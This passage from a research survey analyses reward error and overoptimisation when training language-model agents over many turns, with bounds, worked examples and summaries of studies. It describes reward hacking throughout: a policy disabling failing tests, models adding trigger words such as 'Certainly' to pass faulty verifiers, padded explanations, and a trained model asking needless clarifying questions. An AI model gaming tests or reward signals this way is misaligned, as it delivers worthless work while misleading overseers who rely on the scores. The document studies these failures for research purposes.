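However, the linear bound for reward error requires accurate scores from the reward model. Because comparisons fix only the differences between scores, a reward model could get every comparison right and still have a large $\varepsilon_\pi$. The scores must also be accurate in the states that $\hat\pi$ reaches, but the raters make their comparisons before $\hat\pi$ exists.

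### Labels from an older policy

Suppose the raters labelled trajectories from an older policy, the average error on those trajectories was $\varepsilon$, and no single error exceeds 1. Suppose also that in every state, the total variation between the old and new policies' action probabilities is at most $\delta$. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If $\delta$ is 0.01, the two policies can share random draws so that, in any given state, they choose the same action at least 99% of the time.

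After $t$ turns, the chance that the two policies have ever chosen differently is at most $t\delta$. If they have not, they are in the same state and the old error still applies. If they have, the error could be as large as 1. Adding up over the turns gives

$$\big|\hat J(\hat\pi)-J^*(\hat\pi)\big| \;\le\; H\varepsilon + \sum_{t=1}^{H} t\delta \;=\; H\varepsilon+\frac{\delta H(H+1)}{2}.$$

With $H=50$, $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $\delta=0.01$, the first term is 1.0 and the second is 12.75, out of a possible 50.

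The bound again has a term that grows with the square of the horizon, but that term is multiplied by the policy's drift $\delta$, not by the reward error. Even a reward model with no error on the old trajectories would leave the 12.75 unchanged, so more labels on those trajectories would not reduce it. Labels on states the new policy visits would reduce it, as would a smaller drift. If developers shrink $\delta$ in proportion to $1/H$ as tasks get longer, the whole bound grows only linearly with $H$.

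This worst case is plausible. Suppose the old policy never tampered with tests, so the reward model learned that passing tests are a good sign. The new policy has a 1% chance on each turn of disabling a failing test. After that, every later turn shows passing tests and gets a high score although the work is worthless. Over 50 turns, the reward model overrates about 10.9 turns on average. If the scores went wrong for only five turns after each such act, for example because the full test suite reruns automatically, the expected number of overrated turns would be at most $5\delta H$, or 2.5. The total reward error therefore depends on how long each error lasts, just as the damage from a wrong action depends on whether the policy can recover from it.

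Early drift is the most harmful kind, because a change on turn 1 of 50 can affect every turn. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea in a training method that limits how far the policy may move more tightly at early tokens than at later ones.

### Why the worst cases are often vacuous

A bound that exceeds the largest possible loss gives no information. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for a different error that also comes from drift. The software that generates a model's answers and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities, so training optimises an approximate objective. For an answer of 4,096 tokens and a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token, the classical bound on the approximation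 error is 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1.

They improve on the earlier argument by using the chain rule for KL divergence. Under this rule, the divergence between two policies' trajectories is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. Total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so if the divergence per turn is at most $\kappa$, the distributions over the first $t$ turns differ by at most $\sqrt{t\kappa/2}$ in total variation. This bound grows with the square root of $t$, while the earlier one grew linearly with $t$. When the bound is applied to reward error, the drift term grows like $H^{1.5}$ instead of $H^2$. The table uses $\varepsilon=0.02$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\kappa=0.0002$, the largest KL divergence per turn that guarantees this $\delta$.

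| Turns | Reward error, $H\varepsilon$ | Drift term from $\delta$ | Drift term from $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 12.75 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 50.5 | 6.7 |

The better argument makes a large difference at 100 turns. However, an agent's turn may contain hundreds of tokens, so a drift that is small per token may not be small per turn. For 4,096 tokens, Li, Liu and colleagues reduce the bound from 1,677 to 4.1 under favourable assumptions, but 4.1 is still more than the maximum reward.

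Another common approach limits the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. If no action becomes more than 1.2 times as likely, a 50-turn trajectory can become at most $1.2^{50}$, or about 9,100, times as likely. Multiplying the old error at each turn by the largest possible ratio for the trajectory up to that turn, then summing over turns, gives a bound of about 1,090 on the total error in the running example, where the total cannot exceed 50.

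A simple example shows why such numbers are not very informative. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability on each turn, and the new policy picks the first one 60% of the time. The ratio of new to old probability is 1.2 for the first action and 0.8 for the second. Only a trajectory that takes the first action on all 50 turns reaches the ratio of 9,100, and the new policy produces it about eight times in a trillion attempts. A typical trajectory takes the first action 30 times and the second 20 times, so it is only 2.7 times as likely as before. The worst case would require all the reward errors to be on the few trajectories whose probability rose most.

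The large ratio is sometimes unavoidable in theory. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 paper, proves that coverage measured on whole trajectories can be exponentially worse than coverage measured at each step. It also proves that learning from comparisons of whole trajectories depends on the trajectory measure, even if the true reward is a sum over steps. (A change-of-measure lemma in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) deals with such sums.)

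### How selection turns noise into bias

Errors with random signs partly cancel, but the bounds so far treat every error as harmful. If each turn's score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total error over 100 turns has a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{100}=1$. A constant bias of 0.1 per turn adds up to 10.

The constant bias does no damage if all trajectories have the same length, because it adds the same amount to each and their ranking stays the same. If lengths vary, a bias of 0.05 per turn makes a 60-turn trajectory score 1 higher than an equally good 40-turn trajectory, and training will favour agents that take more turns.

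Noise can also stop cancelling once training or search selects for high scores. Suppose an agent writes 16 equally good replies on a turn, and the noise in their scores again has a standard deviation of 0.1. The reply with the highest score is overrated by 0.18 on average, because the largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77. If the agent repeats this selection on each of 50 turns, the total is overrated by about 8.8. If it generates 16 complete trajectories and picks the one with the highest total, the total is overrated by only 1.25. Selecting on every turn makes the error grow with $H$ instead of $\sqrt H$.

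An overrated total doesn't necessarily mean worse behaviour. In the example, the replies were equally good, so nothing was lost. If true quality varies between the replies as much as the noise does, and both follow normal distributions, picking the highest score still achieves 71% of the improvement that a perfect scorer would. Independent noise of this kind reduces the benefit of selection, but the result is worse than no selection only if the errors favour worse replies.

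A learned reward is especially prone to this because it gives the same wrong score each time the same reply comes up, even if the error began as a rater's random slip. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more frequent. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors, whose probability depends only on whether the answer is right, from systematic errors, which depend on what the answer contains. A policy can learn to trigger a systematic error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, calls a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

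Egashira and colleagues trained two language models on decimal arithmetic and added random and systematic errors to an exact answer checker. Random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final result. Systematic false negatives also only slowed it, even when the checker rejected almost every answer. One model whose correct English answers got no reward learned to answer in Chinese. Systematic false positives did lasting damage, and the amount depended on what triggered them. When any answer containing "Certainly" passed, the model put the word in front of mostly sound reasoning and stopped improving too early. When the trigger was "python", the model learned to write code followed by an arbitrary number, and its true accuracy fell almost to zero.

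The error rate did not predict the damage. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer initially made fewer mistakes than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results. Using the true checker on one training step in ten was mostly enough in the milder cases, but the case that collapsed required it on every second step.

The same contrast appears in a task with a richer reward. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model to explain the decisions of access-control rules, which are simple enough for a program to compute exactly which reasons matter. One faulty verifier checked whether the model's reasons were sufficient but did not penalise irrelevant ones, and the model began to pad its explanations. The verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on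 the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.87. Random errors only diluted the training signal. The effect had the same direction across ten replication runs, but its size varied.

These experiments used single answers, so they cannot show how the damage grows with the horizon. They do show why the average error $\varepsilon$ is a poor guide to what training will do. Suppose a reward model is perfect except for one kind of useless reply, which it scores at 1 instead of 0, and that reply makes up one in 10,000 of the old policy's outputs. The average error is only 0.0001, but a policy that maximises the score may write nothing except that kind of reply. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a similar case, in which a mathematics verifier did well on a fixed test set but training collapsed. The policy had learned to pass by writing a single character, such as an opening brace,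 or a long stretch of meaningless text.

### Overoptimisation, from replies to trajectories

Overoptimisation is the stage of training or search at which a higher learned reward comes with a lower true reward. A calculation in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this with five possible outputs. The learned reward is too high for two poor outputs that are rare at first. With a little optimisation, the good outputs gain the most probability, and the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67. With more optimisation, probability moves to the two overrated outputs, and the average true reward drops to about 0.40.

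The best-known measurements are by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who in 2023 used a fixed reward model as the "true" reward and trained other models to imitate its preferences. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that in those experiments the true reward at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then declined. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that larger reward models gave better true scores in the same experiments, while policy size made little difference.

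Later studies show what determines when the decline starts. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the decline is more apparent when the reward model had less training data. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), accuracy on the best replies matters most, and a reward model that ranks only the top 10% correctly can come close to the ideal result at moderate divergence. The quality of the judge also matters in current rubric-based training, where a language model judges replies against a list of criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained with a weak judge peaked after 200 steps, while one trained with a stronger judge kept improving until the end of training.

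Aouad and colleagues put the amount of data and the amount of optimisation in a single formula. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the best achievable improvement grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}} .$$

Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, there is no more information to guide further optimisation, which then risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The experiments tested the part about data with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 95% or more of the variation in nearly every setting. Because of the logarithm, a small improvement takes much more data. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. The experiments used opening prompts of conversations and chose among sampled replies, without training a policy.

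The horizon matters because KL divergence adds up over turns. Picking the best of $N$ replies adds at most $\log N-(N-1)/N$ nats of divergence, which is 1.8 for $N=16$. Picking the best of 16 on each of 50 turns can add up to 92 nats, while picking the best of 16 complete trajectories adds at most 1.8. If true reward starts to fall at some fixed total divergence $K$, the safe amount per turn over $H$ turns is $K/H$, so an agent with 100 turns could use only a tenth as much divergence per turn as an agent with 10. Nobody knows whether true reward does peak at a fixed total divergence as tasks get longer. Longer trajectories might contain more evidence about the reward or offer more ways to exploit it.

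The closest test on trajectories is *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026), which studies simulated robots that plan by search. At each step, the planner varies a plan from a cloned policy to get 256 alternatives, each 20 steps long. It scores them with a reward model trained on preferences and executes the first action of their weighted average. The planner optimizes the learned reward harder when it puts more weight on the top-scoring plans. Because the simulator also computes the true reward, the experiments can separate the reward model's faults from the planner's.

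Harder search cut the true return by as much as 76%, although the reward models agreed with 75% to 97% of held-out labels. In the worst case, the robot had to open a drawer, and the reward model was trained on 300 comparisons by a human. The cloned policy opened the drawer in all 10 runs, while hard search opened it in none of 20.

That reward model had the highest held-out accuracy, at 97%. Its weakness apparently came from 55 pairs that the rater couldn't tell apart, because the planner mostly had to choose between plans that were about equally good. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when the reward model was trained on all 300 pairs in their true order, and also when 55 random pairs were left out. It never opened the drawer when the 55 pairs left out were the ones the rater couldn't tell apart, even with the rest in their true order.

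Accuracy on old data did not predict accuracy where the planner searched. Another reward model for the drawer, trained on 500 synthetic labels, had 88% held-out accuracy, but its scores for the planner's own alternatives correlated at only 0.07 with their true value. When half of the 500 labels came from the planner's own trajectories, the return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. This fits the drift term in the bound, which more labels from the old states cannot reduce.

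Bakshi and Bose also found that the change in true return within each task was close to $ad-bd^2$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the planner's weights and uniform weights. As $d$ increased, true return rose and then fell for the two walking robots, with a peak near $d=1$. It fell from the start for the drawer and plate-sliding tasks, and rose throughout for the window-opening task. So the law carries over to some extent, but its constants vary a lot between tasks. However, $d$ is measured per planning step, not over the whole episode of 150 or 200 steps, so the result doesn't show how the peak moves with the horizon.

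*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports milder results. A simulated robot repeatedly generated up to 75 short action sequences and executed the one that a faulty simulator scored highest. Across 60 cases, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a perfect scorer. On average, the scorer's errors removed about half of the possible gain, but in some groups of tasks they reversed it. On one set of tasks near simulated human hands, safe completions fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Using more candidates also led to more episodes with at least two unsafe actions that the scorer had rated safe, so the errors did recur within a trajectory.

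No comparable test on language-model agents appears to have been published. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses a language model to choose the best of several complete trajectories and reports better results than a single attempt on all four of its benchmarks, including two for coding agents. Choosing between complete trajectories causes little divergence, so it should be relatively safe. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) finds that tool-using agents generally cheat more often on longer chains of tasks, but it varies only the length of the chain, not how hard training or search optimises the reward. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (May 2026) still listed reward hacking over many turns as future work.

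*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that picks the best possible policy for an imperfect reward on outcomes, where an outcome can be an entire trajectory. It gives conditions under which this ends in disaster unless the reward contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. One condition is that optimising an unrelated reward would be far worse than acting at random. Under the same conditions, an agent with suitably limited abilities produces good outcomes. In this theory, the danger comes from strong optimisation, and the number of turns matters only to the extent that it gives the agent more to optimise over.

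### When a correct reward trains the wrong behaviour

Everything above assumes that training maximises the total learned reward over a trajectory, which makes the middle bracket of the regret zero or negative. Single-turn training breaks this assumption because it omits an action's consequences for later turns. A two-turn example is enough to measure the resulting loss.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to shorten a report without saying whether it is for managers or engineers, and both are equally likely. The assistant can guess or ask. A turn earns 1 if it delivers the right version and 0 otherwise. If the assistant guesses, the user then leaves. If it asks, the user answers, and the assistant then delivers the right version 90% of the time.

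| First turn | Expected reward on turn 1 | Expected reward on turn 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ask | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the reward model reproduces these rewards perfectly, a policy that learns to maximise each turn's score will guess, because 0.5 is more than 0, and it loses 0.4 compared with asking. Both brackets for scoring error are zero, so the whole loss is in the middle bracket. Liu and colleagues point out that many methods for learning from human feedback treat prompts as independent. Here the second prompt depends on the first reply, and the training objective has no term for that dependence.

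Over a 50-turn conversation with 25 such requests, the loss adds up to 10 and grows in proportion to the horizon. But the loss can also compound. Suppose each turn has a 0.1% chance of offering a shortcut that earns slightly more immediately but makes all later work worthless. A policy trained on single turns will take it every time. Over 100 turns, it loses nearly 5 turns' worth of reward, the same as a policy that errs on 0.1% of turns and never repairs a mistake. For short horizons, this loss grows with the square of $H$, even though the example involves no reward error and no drift away from the raters' data.

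The remedy is to score a turn by what it leads to. *Kevin* (2025) does this for a model that writes and then repeatedly refines programs for graphics processors. Each turn's reward includes the discounted results of later turns, so a failed attempt that leads to a fast program still gets credit. (The method of Gao, Zhan and colleagues likewise trains on differences in future reward.)

Scores of this kind depend on how well the assistant performs in later turns. If it got the report right only 40% of the time after asking, guessing would be the better choice, with an expected score of 0.5 against 0.4. A label that preferred guessing would be correct for that assistant but wrong once training had improved it enough, even though the user's wishes had not changed. This is another reason why reward models that account for later turns can go out of date as the policy changes.

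## What happens when single-turn rewards train a model for long conversations?

A model trained on scores for single replies can do badly in a long conversation because the conversation histories may differ from those in its training data, its reward may not account for a reply's later effects, or the scores may be wrong. Most experiments change several of these factors at once. The cleanest early exception is the 2024 work by Gao and colleagues on REFUEL, because their baselines change the histories and the objective separately.

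### How REFUEL learns from finished conversations

REFUEL needs a reward model that can score a finished conversation, but no labels for single turns. In each round, the current policy $\pi_k$ talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn, where it reaches some state $s$. It writes two replies there, $y$ and $y'$, and finishes the conversation once from each. The reward model gives the two finished conversations scores $r$ and $r'$, and the next policy $\pi$ learns, by least squares, to satisfy

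$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_k(y\mid s)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y'\mid s)}{\pi_k(y'\mid s)}\right)\approx r-r' ,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. With $\eta=1$, if the first conversation scores 0.5 higher, the new policy should multiply the odds of $y$ against $y'$ by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65.

The equation comes from the usual objective of maximising $Q$ with a penalty for moving away from $\pi_k$. The exact solution gives each reply a probability proportional to $\pi_k(y\mid s)\,e^{\eta Q(s,y)}$. The normalising constant is the same for both replies, so it cancels in the subtraction, leaving only the difference in $Q$. That difference is unknown, but $r-r'$ equals it on average because both conversations continue from the same state under the same policy. A clarifying question that helps three turns later therefore gets credit without anyone having to rate the question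 itself.

Gao and colleagues prove that after $N$ rounds at least one of the policies, $\hat\pi$, satisfies

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\; H\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}}+H\sqrt{C_s\,C_y\,\epsilon}$$

up to constants. Here $\epsilon$ is the mean squared error of the regression on the policy's own states, and $\pi^*$ can be any policy that the training data cover. The coverage terms measure how well they do so: $C_s$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi^*$ and the trained policies reach a state, and $C_y$ is the same ratio for replies.

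The bound is linear in $H$ only if coverage stays fixed as conversations get longer. If $\epsilon=0.0001$ and $C_sC_y=4$, the second term is 0.1 for 5 turns and 1.0 for 50. If $C_sC_y$ instead grows by 20% with each turn, the term is 0.08 for 5 turns and about 48 for 50. The bound is useless at 50 turns in that case, because a conversation's score cannot exceed 1.

The theorem also defines $J$ using the reward model's scores, so $\epsilon$ measures how well the policy fits those scores, not whether they are correct. If they are wrong, the gap in true reward can exceed the gap in $J$ by the sum of the average scoring errors on the two policies' conversations. This extra loss has no factor of $H$, because each conversation gets only one score.

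### Unfamiliar histories or missing future value?

The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, in conversations of up to five turns that started from reasoning and general chat prompts. The larger Llama-3.1-70B played the user. GPT-4 compared the trained model's conversations with the original model's on 500 test prompts, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

The most useful baselines use REBEL, REFUEL's single-turn predecessor, which applies the same regression to pairs of replies. These baselines and REFUEL cover all four combinations of two choices. The histories come either from a stored dataset or from the model's own conversations, and the model is trained either on only the last reply or on a reply at any turn, which is judged by the finished conversation.

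| Histories | Replies trained | Win rate, turn 1 | Win rate, turn 5 | Average of turns 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Last only | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Own | Last only | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Stored | Any turn | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Own (REFUEL, first round) | Any turn | 54.6% | 59.4% | 56.3% |

At turn 5, switching from stored histories to histories the model generated added 9.4 points when training covered only the last reply, and 4.8 points when it covered any turn. Training on any turn for the rest of the conversation, instead of on only the last reply, added 6.2 points with stored histories and 1.6 with the model's own. This suggests that late in the conversation, covariate shift hurt performance more than omitting future value did. Averaged over all five turns, though, the two changes added about the same amount, between 2 and 3 points each.

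I put limited weight on the turn 5 comparison. With 500 samples, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the differences of 1.6 and 4.8 points could be mostly noise. The 9.4-point gain from training on the model's own histories is also the largest among the three algorithms that Gao and colleagues tried. The gain was 3.6 points with both DPO, which trains directly on preferred and rejected replies, and RLOO, a simple policy-gradient method. Even with this training, DPO's win rate fell from 56.8% to 52.4% over the five turns.

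Conversation length also confounds this comparison. Only about 3% of the stored dialogues had five turns and 54% had just one, whereas the simulated conversations were spread evenly, with about 20% at each length. The models trained on stored histories therefore had much less training on the fifth turn. This could explain part of their decline, and also why last-turn training on stored data had the highest win rate of the four at turn 1. A cleaner test would use the same mix of lengths for stored and simulated conversations.

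Even without these problems, five turns would be weak evidence about scaling. If the total loss grew with the square of the horizon, the loss per turn should rise steadily. In the worst-looking row of the table, 8.8 of the 11.6 points were lost between turns 1 and 2, and the win rate went up and down after that. But a win rate measures only how often the judge prefers one conversation, not by how much, so it can't distinguish linear from quadratic growth in lost reward. It also depends on the opponent. The win rate of Llama-3.1-70B, which received no training in this experiment, fell from 70.4% to 55.4% against the same 8B model.

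A second experiment took the user's questions from existing dialogues, so they didn't depend on the model's answers. On one of its two datasets, last-turn training on stored histories got the highest average score from the reward model, 0.93 against 0.87 for REFUEL. But GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to the original in 70.4% of cases, compared with 79.6% for REFUEL. This is a sign of reward error, which neither better histories nor optimizing over more turns would remove.

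### Higher scores and worse counselling

The counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues shows reward error more directly, because quality fell while the learned reward kept rising. They trained a policy to write the next reply in stored conversations with patients, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. They tested it on MindEval, a benchmark in which the model counsels simulated patients for ten turns and a judge rates each conversation from 1 to 6. The rating peaked at 3.69, then fell to an average of 3.39 over the last 50 of 200 training steps. Two other judges' ratings of the same conversations also fell, from 3.85 to 3.59 and from 3.90 to 3.40.

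Most of this decline came from how the replies sounded over a whole conversation. The rating for natural communication, which covers repeated phrases and formulaic structure, fell from 3.29 to 2.52, while clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54. A single reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, but a patient will notice six of them in ten turns. During training, the reward model scored each new reply after a history that the policy had not written, so it could not detect the policy repeating itself across turns.

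Letting the policy continue its own conversations during training should allow the reward model to score replies that follow the policy's own earlier ones. Baldo and colleagues tried this by starting from a stored conversation and having the policy write up to four replies, with a language model playing the patient in between. The reward model scored each reply given everything before it, and every reply received the mean score as its reward. Each reply's reward therefore reflects its effect on later scores.

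Multi-turn training did not prevent reward hacking. As in single-turn training, the MindEval rating first rose and then fell while the learned reward kept rising. The policy also learned some of the same habits, such as asking several questions in one reply and offering the patient a menu of options. Multi-turn training can remove covariate shift and account for later turns, but here it still maximised incorrect scores.

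More preference data did not solve the problem either. Baldo and colleagues expanded the original set of about 30,000 pairs with about 15,000 more that marked down the habits they had found, then retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and a new policy exploited it through mostly different habits. Their own method, Dynalize, did help. Every five training steps, a language model searches recent replies for habits that the reward model seems to score highly and writes penalties for them, which a judge applies to every reply. With these penalties, the MindEval rating averaged 3.84 at the end of single-turn training, and it also stayed high in the multi-turn version.

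These results don't show that the damage grows with the length of the conversation. Training conversations had at most four new replies, test conversations always had ten turns, and Baldo and colleagues did not compare shorter and longer ones. The same pattern appeared in creative writing, where each task is a single story. The benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 54.8 out of 100, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. So this kind of hacking can happen without a long horizon, although repetition is more annoying in a long conversation.

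### Asking the rater to look ahead

If a score for one reply misses what follows, perhaps the rater should consider the whole conversation when giving it. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* tests this idea in simulated lessons of about ten turns, where a teacher model tries to explain a topic to a student model who may prefer discussion to lectures. Language models also supply the preferences. The experiment compares three kinds of feedback:

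- The judge sees two possible replies at one turn and chooses the one with the better effect on the overall conversation.
- The current policy first finishes the lesson from each of the two replies, and the judge then compares the finished lessons.
- The judge compares two complete lessons that may differ from the first turn.

When both policies were trained with the same kind of reward-based method, a judge preferred the one trained on complete lessons to the one trained on single replies 60% of the time. Another judge, the larger model that had produced the training preferences, preferred complete-lesson training 55% of the time for policies with 770 million parameters and 82% of the time for those with 3 billion. A variant that learns directly from preferences, without a fixed reward model, did better still, beating single-reply training 95% of the time at the larger size.

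Finishing the lesson before judging it didn't help, although it should have accounted for most of the omitted future value. The policy trained this way won only 48.5% of comparisons with the policy trained on unaided judgements. One likely reason is that such labels go out of date as training changes the policy. The experiment did not vary the number of turns, so the advantage of judging complete lessons could be the same in lessons of three turns or thirty.

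*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley et al., 2025) isolates the effect of looking ahead more cleanly. For each possible reply, a simulated user and the model continue the conversation for up to $w$ more turns, and the result is scored to give the reply's reward. The score combines task success, a penalty for length and a rating of how engaging the conversation was. Setting $w=0$ applies the same formula immediately, so it differs from $w=1$, 2 or 3 only in how far the reward looks ahead. In a document-writing task, looking ahead gave better documents, shorter conversations and higher engagement than any of the immediate rewards, and $w=2$ offered a good balance between benefit and computation.

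In one of their examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately provides code that also removes common words, without checking whether the user wants that. Another asks what the user wants. A judge of immediate helpfulness rates the first reply higher because it looks more complete. Both replies score zero for task success, since the first reply's code is wrong and the second contains no code. Only the rewards that account for later turns are clearly higher for the question, because it leads to a correct function a turn or two later.

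Training with look-ahead produced small absolute gains in task success. Compared with the same 8-billion-parameter model prompted to ask questions, it raised the pass rate on coding tasks from 11% to 13% and accuracy on mathematics from 12.5% to 16.5%. In a study where 201 people each wrote a document over at least eight turns, ratings of the original model fell between turns 6 and 9, while ratings of the trained model rose. The study did not include a model trained with $w=0$, so it can't show how much of that difference came from looking ahead.

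Training also made the model ask for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but it directly answered only 72% of the clear ones, down from 90%. A simulated user who never tires of questions could easily encourage this, and a longer look-ahead would not correct it.

### Lost by the second turn

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) provides the most systematic measurements of long conversations. Laban and Hayashi took tasks that are fully stated in one prompt, such as a programming exercise, and split each into pieces that a simulated user revealed one per turn. Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 conversations, performance fell by 39% on average. When the models received all the pieces as a list in one prompt, they kept 95% of their original performance,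 so splitting the tasks lost little information.

Average performance fell mainly because results became less consistent. Laban and Hayashi ran each task ten times and found that the 90th-percentile score dropped by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. Models often guessed at missing details, offered a full solution too early and then kept it after receiving more information.

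This is the kind of failure that the imitation-learning bounds describe, where one bad move leads to states from which the policy doesn't recover. A follow-up test supports this reading. At the end of the conversation, the user restated all the pieces in one message and the model tried again. GPT-4o's score rose from 59% to 77%, compared with 91% when it saw the same list without the earlier conversation. The model had all the information in both cases, so the 14-point gap presumably came from the earlier exchange, including the model's own premature answers.

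But the loss did not build up with the number of turns. In a separate test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Laban and Hayashi split each of 31 tasks into two to eight pieces without changing the content. Both models already did worse with two pieces, and splitting further made little difference. If the second turn cut success from 90% to 65% and every later turn cut it by the same proportion, success would fall to about 9% after eight turns, but the models showed no such decline. The loss seems to depend on whether the model has to begin before it has all the information. Because the test held the total amount of work constant, it doesn't show what happens when each turn adds a new task that depends on the last.

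These results also don't show that single-turn rewards caused the problem, because Laban and Hayashi tested finished models and didn't vary the training. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) accept that performance drops but attribute it to models misunderstanding what users mean, not to a lack of ability. Their method for reducing these misunderstandings made the drop considerably smaller in a range of models.

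Other recent work tries to fix the problem through training. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trains five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to close the gap, then tests them on Laban and Hayashi's benchmark. The ceiling is each original model's score on the single-prompt list. *MAIGO* (2026) distils a model into itself on its own conversations, using cleaned histories as a reference, which makes sense if the model's earlier replies cause its later mistakes.

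### Where multi-turn training adds little

Some studies find no clear benefit from training on several turns. *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. In multi-turn training, the model received a fixed message after each wrong answer telling it to reflect and try again. This gave no clear advantage over single-turn training when the model had eight tries in one conversation, and led to worse results when it had to answer without feedback.

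Liu and colleagues explain that the first prompt already contains the whole problem, and the feedback adds only that the last answer was wrong. An early reply therefore can't obtain anything useful for later turns, so single-turn training misses almost no future value. The reward may also explain why answers without feedback got worse. Two of the three versions gave a correct answer full reward whether it came on the first try or the last, so the model had little reason to get it right immediately. The third version gave less reward for later successes, and those answers worsened less.

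The test has a weakness. Liu and colleagues gave the models eight independent attempts for comparison, but set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable token every time. The eight attempts should therefore have been nearly identical, so the comparison mostly measures a single try. If so, the model with multi-turn training started out worse and made up the difference with its retries.

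In REFUEL's experiments with user questions fixed in advance, training replies at any turn on stored histories brought the win rate on one dataset down to 34%, compared with 70% for training only the last reply. The same thing happened with RLOO, so the drop wasn't specific to REBEL. On the other dataset, the two approaches were within about a point of each other. REFUEL itself, which uses the same long-term objective on the model's own histories, had the highest win rate on both datasets, so training for long-term reward on unfamiliar histories can work much worse than ignoring later turns.

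The outcome seems to depend largely on the kind of task. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026) starts from the same collection of math problems as Liu and colleagues, but reveals each problem over several turns. A model trained only on these conversations, with a memory that it updates during each one, also did well on other long-context data. In an early turn, the model can lose a number it needs for the final answer, so it can learn about every earlier turn from a reward for that answer.

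## Do agents leave the states they were trained on, and does correction there help?

The conversation experiments covered about ten turns at most. Software agents can need 80 turns to fix a bug, so covariate shift has more turns in which to build up. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured this shift in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*. They studied two student models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained by behaviour cloning on runs by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

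### How far the histories drift apart

Lauffer and colleagues picked 10 software problems at random and collected 50 runs from each model. At every turn, an embedding model turned the whole history into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that similar histories got similar lists. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to groups of ten histories from the student and another to groups of ten from the expert. With means $\mu_S,\mu_E$ and covariances $\Sigma_S,\Sigma_E$, the usual form of the Fréchet distance between two such distributions is

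$$\|\mu_S-\mu_E\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\Big(\Sigma_S+\Sigma_E-2(\Sigma_S\Sigma_E)^{1/2}\Big).$$

The distance between the students' runs and the expert's dipped until about turn 10, then rose sharply until turn 30 and steadily after that. The distance between random subsets of the expert's own runs stayed very low, so the rise isn't just an effect of comparing longer texts. Behaviour cloning therefore did not keep the students in the expert's states.

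The distance doesn't measure error, though. A student that reads the same files in a different order, or explains itself in different words, moves away from the expert without doing anything wrong. A single wrong character in a patch hardly changes the embedding but can make the student fail the task. Each history also includes all earlier turns, so a difference from turn 12 is still in the text at turn 40 even if the student has acted like the expert ever since.

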